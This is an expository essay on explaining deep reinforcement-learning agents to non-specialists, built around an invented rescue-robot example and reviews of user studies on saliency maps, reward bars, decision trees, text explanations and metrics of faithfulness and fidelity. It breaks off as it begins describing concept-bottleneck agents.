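# Explaining deep reinforcement-learning agents to non-specialists in words and rules

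## The agent, the observer and what an explanation has to do

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that depends on the result. Nobody tells it which action was correct. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that its actions earn more reward overall. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network selects the action through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, each with adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers have trained such agents to play video games, drive vehicles and operate robots. Explainable reinforcement learning is the study of how to tell people why these agents act as they do.

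The agent's policy is the mapping from what it observes to the action it takes. With s for a situation and a for an action, a deterministic policy π gives one action per situation, π(s) = a; a stochastic policy gives each action a probability. Training aims at a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones usually counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in situation s and following the policy from then on. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching a trapped person and nothing for anything else, and γ is 0.9. If rubble blocks the way and takes one step to clear, clearing it has a Q-value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, although clearing itself earns nothing. Looking into another room first and then coming back would delay the rescue to the fourth step, so that action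 has a Q-value of only 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

Some agents learn these values directly. In Q-learning, as Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, each step of experience corrects the current estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The estimate moves a fraction α of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation, s′. The agent then picks the action with the highest value. When there are too many situations to list, a network approximates the Q-values, the policy or both. Values of 9 and 7.29 rank two actions but don't show which part of the situation made the difference, which is usually what a bystander wants to know.

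### The rescue robot

A simple example, invented so that it can be checked by hand, is a robot that searches a damaged building. It has five yes/no readings (battery low, person visible, light on, rubble ahead, unexplored room nearby) and four actions (recharge, clear, rescue and explore). Its network amounts to an ordered list of tests, and the first test that holds determines the action.

| Test, in order | Action | Situations (of 32) | Situations possible in training (of 16) |
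|---|---|---|---|
| Battery low | Recharge | 16 | 8 |
| Light on and rubble ahead | Clear | 4 | 2 |
| Light on | Rescue | 4 | 2 |
| None of the above | Explore | 8 | 4 |

Five yes/no readings make 32 possible situations, but only 16 could occur in training, because lights were on exactly where people were visible. None of the tests uses the reading "person visible". In training, a robot that headed for lights earned the same reward as one that headed for people, so the rewards could not push the network towards the right reading. Outside training, the robot that headed for lights would pass an injured person in an unlit room and dig its way into a lit, empty one.

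Real agents make this kind of mistake. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game whose only reward is a coin. During training, they always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

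The decision to be explained is the rescue robot's choice to clear the rubble ahead of it. Its battery is fine, a person is visible, a light is on and an unexplored room is nearby. The robot would have made the same choice with the light on and nobody there. Yet almost anyone watching would say that it is digging its way to the person. That explanation is a rationalisation, a plausible account that isn't based on how the network arrived at the action.

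### Why the network does not explain itself

The robot's policy is easy to follow because it is written as tests. A real network consists of unlabeled weights, often millions of them. Each weight multiplies a number that earlier layers have computed from many parts of the input. No single weight stands for "light on", and the equivalent of a test for rubble may be spread across hundreds of weights.

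Researchers can sometimes work out, at least in part, how a trained network chooses its actions. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board, and the team inspected every one by hand. In 59 they found pieces of a plan. A high number on a square meant that a box, or the player, would later move from that square in the direction belonging to the channel. When the team wiped what those 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of puzzles solved dropped by 57.6%; wiping the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. They could not label 21 of the channels. This explanation is partial, covers an agent for one small game, and took specialists to produce. Most people would also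 need its terms, such as channels and kernels, explained to them.

The less demanding methods were mostly developed for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, such as photographs into cats and dogs. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, grant that these methods will run on an agent, because at the moment of choice an agent also takes an input and returns one output. But they object that such methods leave out some causes of an agent's action. A classifier's answer depends on the picture and the weights, whereas an agent can act because of an earlier step or to bring about a later result.

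They illustrate this with a small grid on which an agent must pick up a key and carry it to the lock of the same colour. Some squares are ice, which occasionally brings a large penalty. If the agent steps to the right, the reason may be that it picked up the blue key earlier, that the blue lock lies that way, or that its training favoured a fast route over a safe one. A saliency map, a picture that marks the parts of the input that most affect the agent's choice, could at best highlight the lock and the ice, without showing that the agent is heading for the lock and accepting the risk of the ice.

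*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) argues that a non-expert mostly wants to know what the agent's learned behaviour is likely to lead to, and whether the agent rates that outcome as good or bad. For the rescue robot, the answer would be that clearing the rubble opens the way to a rescue. This correctly explains why training left this habit in the network, but not which reading the robot's choice now depends on. A person who hears only about the rescue will go on assuming that the robot responds to people.

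Agents also lack the correct answers that come with every photograph in a classifier's training set, because nobody has written down the right action for each situation a robot might meet. An observer often cannot tell whether an odd-looking move is an error or a step towards a later reward. Gajcin and Dusparic point out that some explanation methods draw on a training set, which has no natural equivalent in reinforcement learning. Researchers can substitute records of the agent's own runs, but those records may not show what the agent responds to. Lamps and people always appeared together in the rescue robot's training, so records of that training could not reveal which of the two it follows.

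### The naive observer

What counts as an explanation depends heavily on the audience. Mohseni et al. (2018), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, sort audiences into AI novices, data experts and AI experts. *Better Together?* (2024) describes novices as people who may use AI products in daily life but have little or no expertise in machine learning.

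A naive observer is a novice who also does not know the agent. They have only the explanation and what they can see. In front of the rescue robot, they see a heap of rubble, a lamp, a person and a machine that starts to dig. They do not know how the robot was trained, so they have no reason to suspect that lamps and people always appeared together during training. They cannot understand an explanation that relies on the term "Q-value", or one that makes sense only to someone who remembers the training building.

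Little of the field's work is aimed at non-specialists. *Better Together?* classes the established techniques as tools for experts. These include LIME and SHAP, which score how much each part of an input contributed to an output, and surrogates, which are simple models that imitate a complicated one. Gajcin and Dusparic reach a similar conclusion in their table of explanation methods for reinforcement learning. They assign decision-tree surrogates and saliency maps to developers and experts, and mark only two families as suitable for everyone: summaries that show selected moments of an agent's behaviour, and contrastive explanations, which answer "why this action rather than that one?" These judgements apply to the methods as their inventors presented them. A decision tree with three plainly worded questions may not need an expert to read it, even if one with three hundred does.

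### One decision or the whole policy

A local explanation accounts for one decision. For example, the robot cleared the rubble because its battery was fine, a light was on and there was rubble ahead. A global explanation accounts for the whole policy, as the table of tests does for the rescue robot. Mohseni et al. note a common belief that local explanations overwhelm novices less. Local explanations are shorter, but someone who has heard only why the robot cleared rubble this time doesn't know what it will do when the battery runs down.

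In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) pooled three earlier surveys and counted 192 papers about whole policies, 105 about single actions and 11 about trajectories, meaning the course of one episode. They argue that some questions fall between a single action and a whole policy. Their example is a music recommender that plays the same song for 10% of queries. Each choice of the song looks fine by itself, so a local explanation has nothing unusual to explain, while an explanation of the whole policy would bury the habit under everything else the system does. The rescue robot's preference for lamps is a similar habit, and it will not show in a single decision made when a person is standing under the lamp.

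Engineers can train an opaque network and explain it afterwards, for instance by training a decision tree to imitate it. Researchers call such explanations post-hoc. Engineers can instead build the policy from the start as rules, a tree or an equation that a person can read, which researchers call intrinsic interpretability. Saulières lists 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that train a readable imitation.

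A readable policy is attractive because the rules that people read are the same rules that choose the action. However, it doesn't help explain an agent that already runs on a neural network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language-processing systems, also argue that a claim that a system is "inherently interpretable" must be verified. They give the example of attention mechanisms, which weight the parts of a network's input. Researchers had treated those weights as built-in explanations until later work cast doubt on them.

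### Fidelity, faithfulness and usefulness

People praise explanations for different merits, often using the same word. Fidelity applies to surrogates and is the share of situations in which the surrogate picks the same action as the agent. A tree that matches the rescue robot in 24 of 32 situations has a fidelity of 75%. This figure depends as much on the choice of situations as on the tree.

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones the network's computation used. Jacovi and Goldberg separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They warn against asking people to judge faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether the stated reasons were the real ones would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, since a short account of a long computation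 must leave something out, and they would prefer that researchers measure degrees of faithfulness.

The word "faithful" has no settled meaning. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which deals with language models, proposes that an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This is easy to test, but the result depends on which inputs count as related. If lamps and people appear together in all of them, "it goes to people" counts as faithful even if the agent is actually going to the lamps.

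An explanation is useful if it lets a person do something they could not do before, such as predict the robot's next action or spot a fault. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, call this actionability, an explanation's ability to change what people do, and they want researchers to measure it by observing behaviour. They complain that researchers in the field rely heavily on measures of fidelity and performance, and that when researchers do involve human participants, they commonly ask for opinions, such as how well people feel they have understood.

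An explanation can meet any one of these standards and fail another. Replacing "light on" with "person visible" in the rescue robot's tests produces a list that picks the same action as the network in all 16 training situations, a fidelity of 100%, but gives a reason the network never uses. A printout of every multiplication behind the decision to clear rubble is as faithful as an account can be, but the naive observer cannot use it. The sentence "it clears rubble to get to people" is unfaithful, but it is useful as long as people and lamps coincide, because it lets that observer predict the robot correctly.

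Testing the altered list on all 32 situations would show that it differs from the network. The two disagree in the 8 situations where the battery is fine and only one of lamp and person is present, so the list's fidelity falls to 75%. Low fidelity is therefore evidence against faithfulness, but high fidelity supports it less than it appears to, because two programs can agree on every input and still compute their answers differently.

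Jacovi and Goldberg construct an extreme case of an explanation that is useful without being faithful. A system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users are drawn to the better-looking highlights and so make better decisions, even though the highlights show nothing about how the system computed its answer.

The Atari game Pong provides a less contrived example. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, recount what earlier researchers found when they drew importance maps, a form of saliency map, for agents trained on the game. The agents were estimating the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which moves up and down with the ball in this game. But the maps marked the ball and both paddles, where a sensible player would look, so viewers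 could easily conclude that the agents were following the ball. Researchers discovered the dependence on the opponent only when they hid it or changed how it moved, and the agents played worse.

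## How much a newcomer can follow, and in what form

A newcomer watching a robot work has little time and no manual. Whether they can use an explanation depends on how many conditions it contains, whether they already know its terms, whether it is limited to the question they asked, and how far into the future it goes. Researchers have measured the effects of length and unfamiliar terms fairly directly. There is less evidence on the other two factors, and some of it is about what people liked rather than what they could do.

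### Length and new terms

The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items at once in working memory, the short-term store they use while thinking something through. An item can be a group of smaller pieces. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the string CIAFBINSA. Only people who know the agencies can remember its nine letters as three items, CIA, FBI and NSA.

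Lage and colleagues measured how much harder different kinds of complexity make an explanation to follow. They invented a machine-learning system that recommended meals or medicines to aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. The team wrote the explanations by hand as sets of rules. Each rule listed conditions, such as "sunny" or "grumpy", and the groups of food or medicine that would suit the alien under those conditions. Participants had to choose a recommendation that fitted the rules, check whether a given one fitted, or work out whether changing one observation would change that answer.

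The team recruited 150 people for each of six experiments through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Between 52 and 70 people per experiment passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis. The table shows how much longer their correct answers took with each addition.

| Addition to the explanation | Extra seconds, medicines | Extra seconds, meals |
|---|---|---|
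| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more item in each line's answer | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more newly defined concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

New concepts significantly slowed participants' responses for both medicines and meals, while repetition had no significant effect on response time for either. Extra lines had a significant effect for only one, and the paper's text and table disagree about which. None of the additions significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder explanations made people slower instead of causing more errors. An observer who cannot take the extra seconds may make the mistakes that these participants avoided.

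Giving a group of conditions its own name also slowed people down. Participants were about 13 seconds faster with medicines, and 8 seconds faster with meals, when the rules spelled out the conditions each time instead of defining a term and reusing it. For the rescue robot, this is a reason not to define a "dig site" as a place with a light on and rubble ahead and then tell people that the robot clears dig sites. The sentence is shorter, but the observer has to remember the definition.

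Participants had only just encountered these terms. Words people already know are easier to follow, but which words those are depends on the person. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) presents PolicyExplainer, a system that can explain drug recommendations for HIV patients using features such as the number of infected macrophages, a type of immune cell. An HIV researcher can understand this immediately, but a newcomer would need "macrophages" defined first, unlike "rubble" or "battery".

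The type of question mattered even more than the length of the rules. In the experiments on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to work out the effect of a changed observation than to choose a recommendation, and they got it wrong more often. Someone watching the rescue robot needs to answer this kind of question, such as whether it would still dig if the lamp went out. Telling them the answer is safer than leaving them to derive it from a list of rules.

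### One question, and how far ahead to look

When people explain an event to each other, they rarely list every cause. They usually explain why it happened rather than something else they expected, according to Tim Miller's 2019 review of the social science of explanation, as summarised in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022). The expected alternative is called the foil. The speaker can leave out everything the event and the foil have in common, so only a few causes need to be named. The contrast makes sense only if the two are similar enough to compare.

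The rescue robot's decision to clear rubble depends on three conditions, and each foil picks out a different one:

- Why clear rather than rescue? There is rubble ahead.
- Why clear rather than explore? A light is on.
- Why clear rather than recharge? The battery is fine.

All three answers are correct and about as short as they can be. However, someone who asks only why the robot isn't going straight to the rescue will hear about the rubble but not the lamp. A contrastive answer suits the question asked, but a reader who takes it as the whole reason will be misled.

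How much of the future an explanation covers also depends on the question. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* describes a method that turns a person's "why not do this instead?" into a second policy, which follows the person's suggestion for a while and then gradually returns to what the agent learned. A program simulates both policies for a chosen number of steps, describes the results in ordinary terms such as "in a trap" or "at the goal", and reports what would happen under one policy but not the other.

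The number of steps simulated can change the answer. In the earlier choice between clearing the rubble and looking into another room first, neither action has earned the rescue robot anything after one step, so an explanation that stops there makes the choice look arbitrary. After two steps, clearing has led to a rescue. After four, both actions have, and the only difference is that clearing did so sooner. But if the observer only wants to know what made the robot start digging, the current readings are enough, and describing future steps would be a distraction.

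The same paper reports a survey of 82 people, who chose between pairs of explanations for an agent crossing a small grid with traps and a monster. They preferred explanations of the agent's strategy to explanations of its next action, and explanations with ample information to those with little. The survey did not test how well people understood the explanations. The researchers note that the best next move on this grid was usually obvious, so explaining it may have seemed pointless.

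Narayanan and colleagues tested how well people could use a contrastive explanation. Participants saw a position in a 20-by-20 maze and a decision tree, and had to predict which of five moves the agent would make. In a complete tree, every path ended in a move. The contrastive tree relied on a simple policy that participants had memorised as the habits of a player called Alice. She went up in one half of the maze, down in the other, and stayed put if something blocked her. Wherever the agent would do the same as Alice, the path ended in her name instead of a move.

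Small trees had 4 or 5 end points and large ones 9 or 10. Each participant answered eight questions, which covered both kinds of tree in every combination of sizes. Participants answered faster with the complete tree when both trees were large and when the complete tree was smaller. When the contrastive tree was smaller, there was no significant difference in speed. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 92% without significant differences, and the contrastive trees were not significantly better on any measure.

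A likely reason is that recalling Alice's habits used up whatever time the shorter tree saved. This result doesn't overturn Tim Miller's account, because in conversation the foil is the listener's own expectation, not a policy memorised a few minutes earlier. The experiment also asked people to predict moves from a whole policy, not to follow the answer to a single "why this rather than that?" Still, the result suggests avoiding explanations of the form "the same as the old model, except…" for people who never knew the old model. "It goes to lamps, not people" is also a contrast, but with an assumption the observer has already made.

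The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 participants, about two in five, for failing the practice questions twice. Some were probably rushing to get paid, but they did not show that they could read a decision tree reliably after instructions. The results therefore describe only the people who found trees manageable.

### Saliency maps and reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested two forms of explanation on 124 people at Oregon State University. They excluded computer-science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. But most participants (97) had played at least ten hours of real-time strategy games, the genre on which the team modelled its own simplified game.

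On each turn, the agent had to attack something in one of four quarters of a map. It gained points for harming enemies and lost points for harm to itself or its friends. After destroying its target, it moved to a new map with its remaining health.

To make the saliency maps, the researchers changed one property of an object, such as its health or whether it was a friend, and measured how much the network's output changed. The larger the change in output, the brighter they drew the object. They told participants that the maps were like seeing where the AI's eyes fall.

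Reward bars displayed what the agent expected to gain or lose from each possible attack, split into six kinds of reward, such as damage to a friendly fort or the destruction of an enemy one. The researchers trained a separate network for each kind of reward, c, so that the bars for an action add up to its Q-value:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

One group saw the maps, one saw the bars, one saw both and one saw neither. Everyone worked through the same 14 decisions in a two-hour session. For each decision, they first predicted what the agent would attack and said why, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received, so an explanation could help only with later decisions. At the end, participants described in their own words how the agent worked. The researchers scored these descriptions mainly on four basic ideas, each worth 25%. One of these ideas was that the agent aims to maximise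 its score.

People who saw both bars and maps gave better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005, meaning a gap this large would arise about once in 200 times if the explanations made no difference). People who saw only bars or only maps did not do significantly better than people who saw neither. As a group, everyone who saw bars, with or without maps, did better than everyone who did not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for maps gave a weaker result (p = 0.086).

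People also learned different things from the two forms. Of the 46 participants who mentioned that the agent maximised its score, 36 had seen the bars. Eight people, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent predicted penalties for harming friends even when it was attacking enemies. This fault was left over from random moves during its training. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death, 10 had seen the maps.

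The results for predictions were much less consistent. No group improved over the session, and the group that did best changed from one decision to the next. At the tenth decision, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, mainly to protect its own health. Everyone who had seen only the bars got this wrong. The bars showed expected gains and losses, but not what in the scene they were based on. The other groups did no better than the 25% expected from guessing, so adding maps gave a few people the information they needed but didn't solve the problem.

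At three other decisions, people with both forms did worst and people with no explanation did best. In one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health. A participant without explanations gave exactly that reason, while some of those with both forms tried to account for everything they had seen. At every decision, seeing both forms added more time, relative to the control group, than maps alone and bars alone added combined. People with both forms ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

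The people who described the agent best were the worst at predicting some of its decisions. Someone summarizing an agent after two hours can use more material than someone trying to predict its next move, and a naive observer watching a robot is closer to the second situation. At four decisions, at least 75% of the people given no explanation still predicted correctly. Anderson and colleagues suggest giving explanations on demand.

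### The same policy as a tree, as text and as a picture

In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) presented the same policy in four forms: a decision tree, a paragraph of text, simplified and indented text, and a short program of if-else statements. The policy controlled a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway. It was itself a decision tree, with three levels of tests, so the explanations didn't need to approximate it.

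Each of 231 online participants saw one form. They first watched a one-minute video of the car, then watched four short clips and predicted what the car would do next, choosing from five options and rating their confidence. They then answered the same questions again with the explanation in front of them. The main score compares the two rounds:

score = Σ (confidence × result) after − Σ (confidence × result) before

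The result is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and confidence runs from 0.2 to 1. Greater confidence raises the score if the prediction is correct and lowers it if the prediction is wrong.

The tree worked best for prediction. After adjusting for people's earlier performance, Tambwekar and Gombolay estimate that readers of the tree got 1.26 more answers right, out of four, than readers of the simplified text, and 1.14 more than readers of the plain paragraph. On the confidence-weighted score, which ranges from −8 to 8, readers of the tree scored 2.5 points higher than readers of the simplified text, and readers of the program scored 1.4 points higher than that same simplified-text group.

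Participants rated the simplified text as more useful than either the tree or the program, although it had helped them less in predicting what the car would do. If the researchers had only asked which explanation people found useful, they would have recommended a less helpful one. Participants found the program harder to use than any other form, and one called it "functionally useless". Their trust did not differ measurably between forms.

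The simplified text compared more favorably with the tree and the program among people with little computer-science experience, but that alone doesn't show that beginners did better with the text than with the tree. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any such experience, so a few programmers are unlikely to account for the tree's overall lead. The tree may have led because its readers answer three questions and ignore every other branch, while readers of a paragraph first have to find the sentence that applies.

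Lage and colleagues had a similar impression when they piloted their rules about aliens, which seemed easier to follow as separate lines than as paragraphs. This matters for any plan to explain an agent in words, because sentences are comfortable to read, but a particular rule is hard to find in a long run of them.

Mishra and colleagues compared pictures with text. Their PolicyExplainer system trains a decision tree to imitate the agent and answers questions about why the agent took an action, why it didn't take another, and when it takes a given action. It draws each answer as a coloured line through the features that mattered and their values. For the text, they used an established method that answers in sentences. Ten graduate students in computer science, none with much experience of reinforcement learning, used both on a simulated taxi that picks up and drops off a passenger.

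All ten participants preferred the pictures and rated them 6 or 7 out of 7 for ease of understanding. They took about 40 seconds to feel they understood a picture answering "why?" and 98 seconds for the text. For "when?", both took about 56 seconds. The text times leave out several attempts that people abandoned, so they make the text seem quicker to understand than it was.

This is weaker evidence for pictures than it looks, because participants were comparing a short picture with long text. The text listed every condition under which the agent would take the action, whereas PolicyExplainer showed only the conditions on one path through its tree, or on the three most common paths for a "when?" question. Participants also decided for themselves when they had understood, and nobody checked whether they were right. Several complained about the length of the text, so a brief sentence might have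 worked nearly as well as the picture.

### Rosenfeld's four measures

User studies are slow, and designers would like to judge an explanation before showing it to anyone. In *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Rosenfeld (2021) proposes four measures for this. He distrusts user studies, partly because researchers may design them in ways that confirm what they already believe.

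| Measure | What it records | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| D, performance difference | How much better the opaque model performs than the best transparent one | The difference itself |
| R, rules | Number of rules in the explanation | λ × (rules − c) |
| F, features | Number of features used to build it | λ × (features − c) |
| S, stability | How similar the explanation stays after small changes to the data | λ × (1 − similarity) |

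Designers subtract the penalties for R, F and S from a performance score. Each rule or feature beyond the first c adds a penalty of λ. In Rosenfeld's example, λ is 0.005 and c is 1, so five rules carry a penalty of 0.02. With the same values, the rescue robot's four rules carry a penalty of 0.015 and its three features a penalty of 0.01. Rosenfeld suggests that about seven might be a suitable value for c, based on George Miller's estimate, in which case the robot's rules and features would carry no penalty.

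D is the difference in performance between an opaque model and the best readable one. If an opaque model detects cancer with 99.5% accuracy and the best readable one manages 95.5%, the designer has to decide whether the extra four percentage points justify using a model that nobody can follow. If D is zero, Rosenfeld says, the designer should use the readable model.

For S, the designer resamples the data slightly, produces the explanation again and compares the two versions. A standard measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of items they share by the number of distinct items across the two. Suppose one sample of the rescue robot's training records yields an explanation using battery, light and rubble, and another yields battery, person and rubble. They share two items out of four, so their similarity is 0.5. This instability would be a useful warning that the designer cannot use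 the records to tell lamps from people.

Rosenfeld's paper is a proposal with worked examples but no experiments, and he leaves λ and c to be set by user studies. The studies above suggest that a single penalty per rule or feature is inadequate. For Lage and colleagues' participants, a newly defined concept added at least five times as much time as an extra line. Rosenfeld allows a constructed feature to count as one if the intended user understands it as well as any other, but a designer cannot tell from a count whether that is true.

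Counting rules also ignores how much each rule contains. The rescue robot's four tests need only four conditions because they are read in order, and "light on, so rescue" applies only once the battery and rubble tests have failed. Written as four rules that a person can read in any order, the same policy needs nine conditions, although R is still 4. The counts also leave out format. Tambwekar and Gombolay's four versions of the highway policy had the same logic but produced clearly different predictions.

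The most serious gap is that an explanation can score well on all four measures and still give the wrong reason. The earlier altered list, with "person visible" in place of "light on", still has four rules and three features, and D is zero in training. A method that always picks "person visible" over "light on" when the records can't separate them would also be perfectly stable. Rosenfeld's advice for when D is zero would even make sense here, because a robot that ran on the altered list would be better at rescuing people.

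### What a missing condition costs

Rosenfeld prefers fewer rules because he assumes simple explanations are better, and he cites an experiment with 3,800 people in which more detail made performance worse. But Lage and colleagues describe a study of a recommendation system, by Kulesza and others, which found that completeness, meaning the whole truth and not just accurate parts of it, was important for understanding correctly how the system worked. These findings are compatible if some details change the reader's predictions and others don't.

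We can use the rescue robot to count what each condition contributes. The table shows the results of checking rules an observer might hear for "it will clear the rubble" against all 32 situations.

| Conditions given | Situations they fit | Robot clears in |
|---|---|---|
| Battery fine, light on, rubble ahead | 4 | 4 |
| Light on, rubble ahead | 8 | 4 |
| Battery fine, rubble ahead | 8 | 4 |
| Battery fine, light on | 8 | 4 |
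| Rubble ahead | 16 | 4 |
| Battery fine, light on, rubble ahead, person visible | 2 | 2 |

The three conditions in the top row are a minimal sufficient reason, meaning that together they determine the action and none can be removed. Removing any one makes the rule wrong in half of the situations it fits, and shortening it to "rubble ahead" makes it wrong in three quarters. The shortest version is the easiest to remember, but it would lead the observer to expect the robot to dig in dark rooms, where it goes off to explore instead.

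Adding the person as a fourth condition causes a different problem. The rule takes longer to read and gives the observer a worse idea of the robot. Its predictions are never false, but it doesn't cover lit rooms with nobody in them, where the robot also digs, and it may lead the observer to think that the person is part of the reason for digging.

These counts treat all situations as equally common, which they won't be in a real building. If the battery is low only 5% of the time when there is a light and some rubble, an explanation that omits the battery will mislead people in 5% of those cases instead of half. A designer might reasonably accept that for a passer-by, but a robot that unexpectedly leaves to recharge is a serious matter for someone waiting behind the rubble, however rarely it happens.

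A designer who has to leave something out can at least show the reader how much is missing. PolicyExplainer puts a small pie chart above each answer to show the share of situations in which it holds, so a person who reads only the most common case knows there are others. The rescue robot's explanation doesn't need cutting, since "Unless its battery is low, it clears rubble wherever a light is on" states all three conditions in thirteen words.

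## Giving the agent's inputs names that people know

The rescue robot's readings came with names, but most deep reinforcement-learning agents receive inputs without them. An agent that plays an Atari video game typically gets a grid of pixels, and one that balances a pole gets four decimal numbers. "Pixel 8,412 was grey" means nothing to a newcomer, so an explanation first needs named features. An expert can write the names, a program can find objects in the image, or engineers can build the agent so that it chooses its actions using only named concepts.

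### Predicates written by an expert

A predicate is a named yes/no test on a situation, such as "battery low". In Cartpole, a standard practice problem, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on top of it. The agent's inputs are four numbers that give the position and speed of the cart and the angle and turning speed of the pole. *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work that translated these numbers into predicates such as "pole falling left", "pole standing up" and "cart near middle".

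To test whether the predicates kept enough information, the researchers built a second agent that had only the predicates and a record of what the original agent did in each situation the predicates described. It kept the pole up for the full 200 steps in 78.16% of runs, against 78.65% for the original. But the two agents moved the cart differently, with a correlation of only 0.26. The predicates were good enough for the task, but this doesn't prove that the original agent relied on the same features.

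Larger tasks need more predicates. The same team wrote ten for Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soup. They cover what each cook is holding, the state of the pot, the way to six kinds of object and the direction of the partner. Each predicate has several possible values, such as "holding an onion" or "holding a dish", so it stands for a group of yes/no tests. Together they allow 37,324,800 different descriptions, of which 8,566 appeared in the team's largest record of an agent's behaviour.

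An expert may also put more into a name than the agent has worked out. The six predicates about objects give the next move on the quickest route to each object. The team had to supply that route-finding, and the network may do nothing like it, so the explanation "It went left because that is the way to the pot" may sound sensible only because of the expert's work. Experts must also choose cut-offs, such as the charge below which a battery counts as low, unless a program sets them from data.

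### Objects found in the image

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, used a program to find the objects in the game Ms. Pac-Man. They gave it a small picture of each kind of object, which it slid across the screen to look for matches. It then painted over one object at a time in the background colour, ran the agent's network again and recorded the change in the Q-value of the chosen action:

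w = Q(s, a) − Q(s₀, a)

Here s₀ is the screen without the object. A positive w means the object raises the return the agent expects, as food might, and a negative w means the object lowers that return, as a ghost might. The program shades each object by its w, producing a saliency map of whole objects instead of scattered pixels.

Forty people tried these maps. They first watched short clips and judged whether a set of maps came from the same clip. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then predicted Ms. Pac-Man's next move, half of them using maps and half using ordinary screenshots. The map group got 58.0% right and the screenshot group 56.5%, which is not a significant difference. In one scene, 75% of the screenshot group expected her to go left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly expected her to continue down towards some pellets. But the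 maps showed objects only as unlabelled shaded shapes, so viewers had to work out what each one was.

Shading an object in a saliency map also does not prove that the object caused the agent's action. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) recommend using saliency maps to explore an agent's behaviour, not to explain it.

Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, did not use the small pictures. Their program treats the most common colour on the screen as background and groups touching pixels of the same colour into sprites, the game designers' word for movable images. It records each sprite's appearance, position and velocity. The researchers then trained a decision tree to predict the agent's action from these records.

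On runs that the tree had not seen, it chose the same action as the agent at least 90% of the time in the eleven games with simple graphics. Its accuracy was lower in Demon Attack (67.8%) and Boxing (58.0%), where the sprites are more complicated. Accuracy also depends on how varied the runs are. When the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, accuracy in Asterix fell from 95.7% to 66.9%.

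Sieusahai and Guzdial also altered the sprites that mattered most to a surrogate tree, and the agent changed its action in 72% of cases on average. In Boxing, where the tree was least accurate, the agent did so in 86%. This suggests that the agent responds to those sprites, but the evidence would be stronger if the study had also altered sprites that the tree ignored, for comparison.

The program finds sprites without human help, but people have no words for some of them. In Breakout, the ball and the paddle are the same colour, so the program treats a ball touching the paddle as a third object. Sieusahai and Guzdial did not test their explanations on people.

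They think the tree did badly in Boxing because its features did not relate objects to each other. Suppose a boxer punches whenever the opponent is within reach. A tree given only each boxer's position needs separate branches for different parts of the ring, but a tree given the distance between them needs a single test. The rescue robot's "rubble ahead" also describes a relation between the rubble and the robot, so a list of objects with their positions would not contain it.

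### Policies that act only through named concepts

In a concept bottleneck, engineers split the policy in two. One part turns the input into named concepts, and the other chooses an action from those concepts alone. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, put two bottlenecks in a row and called the result a successive concept bottleneck agent, or SCoBot:

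screen → objects → relations → action

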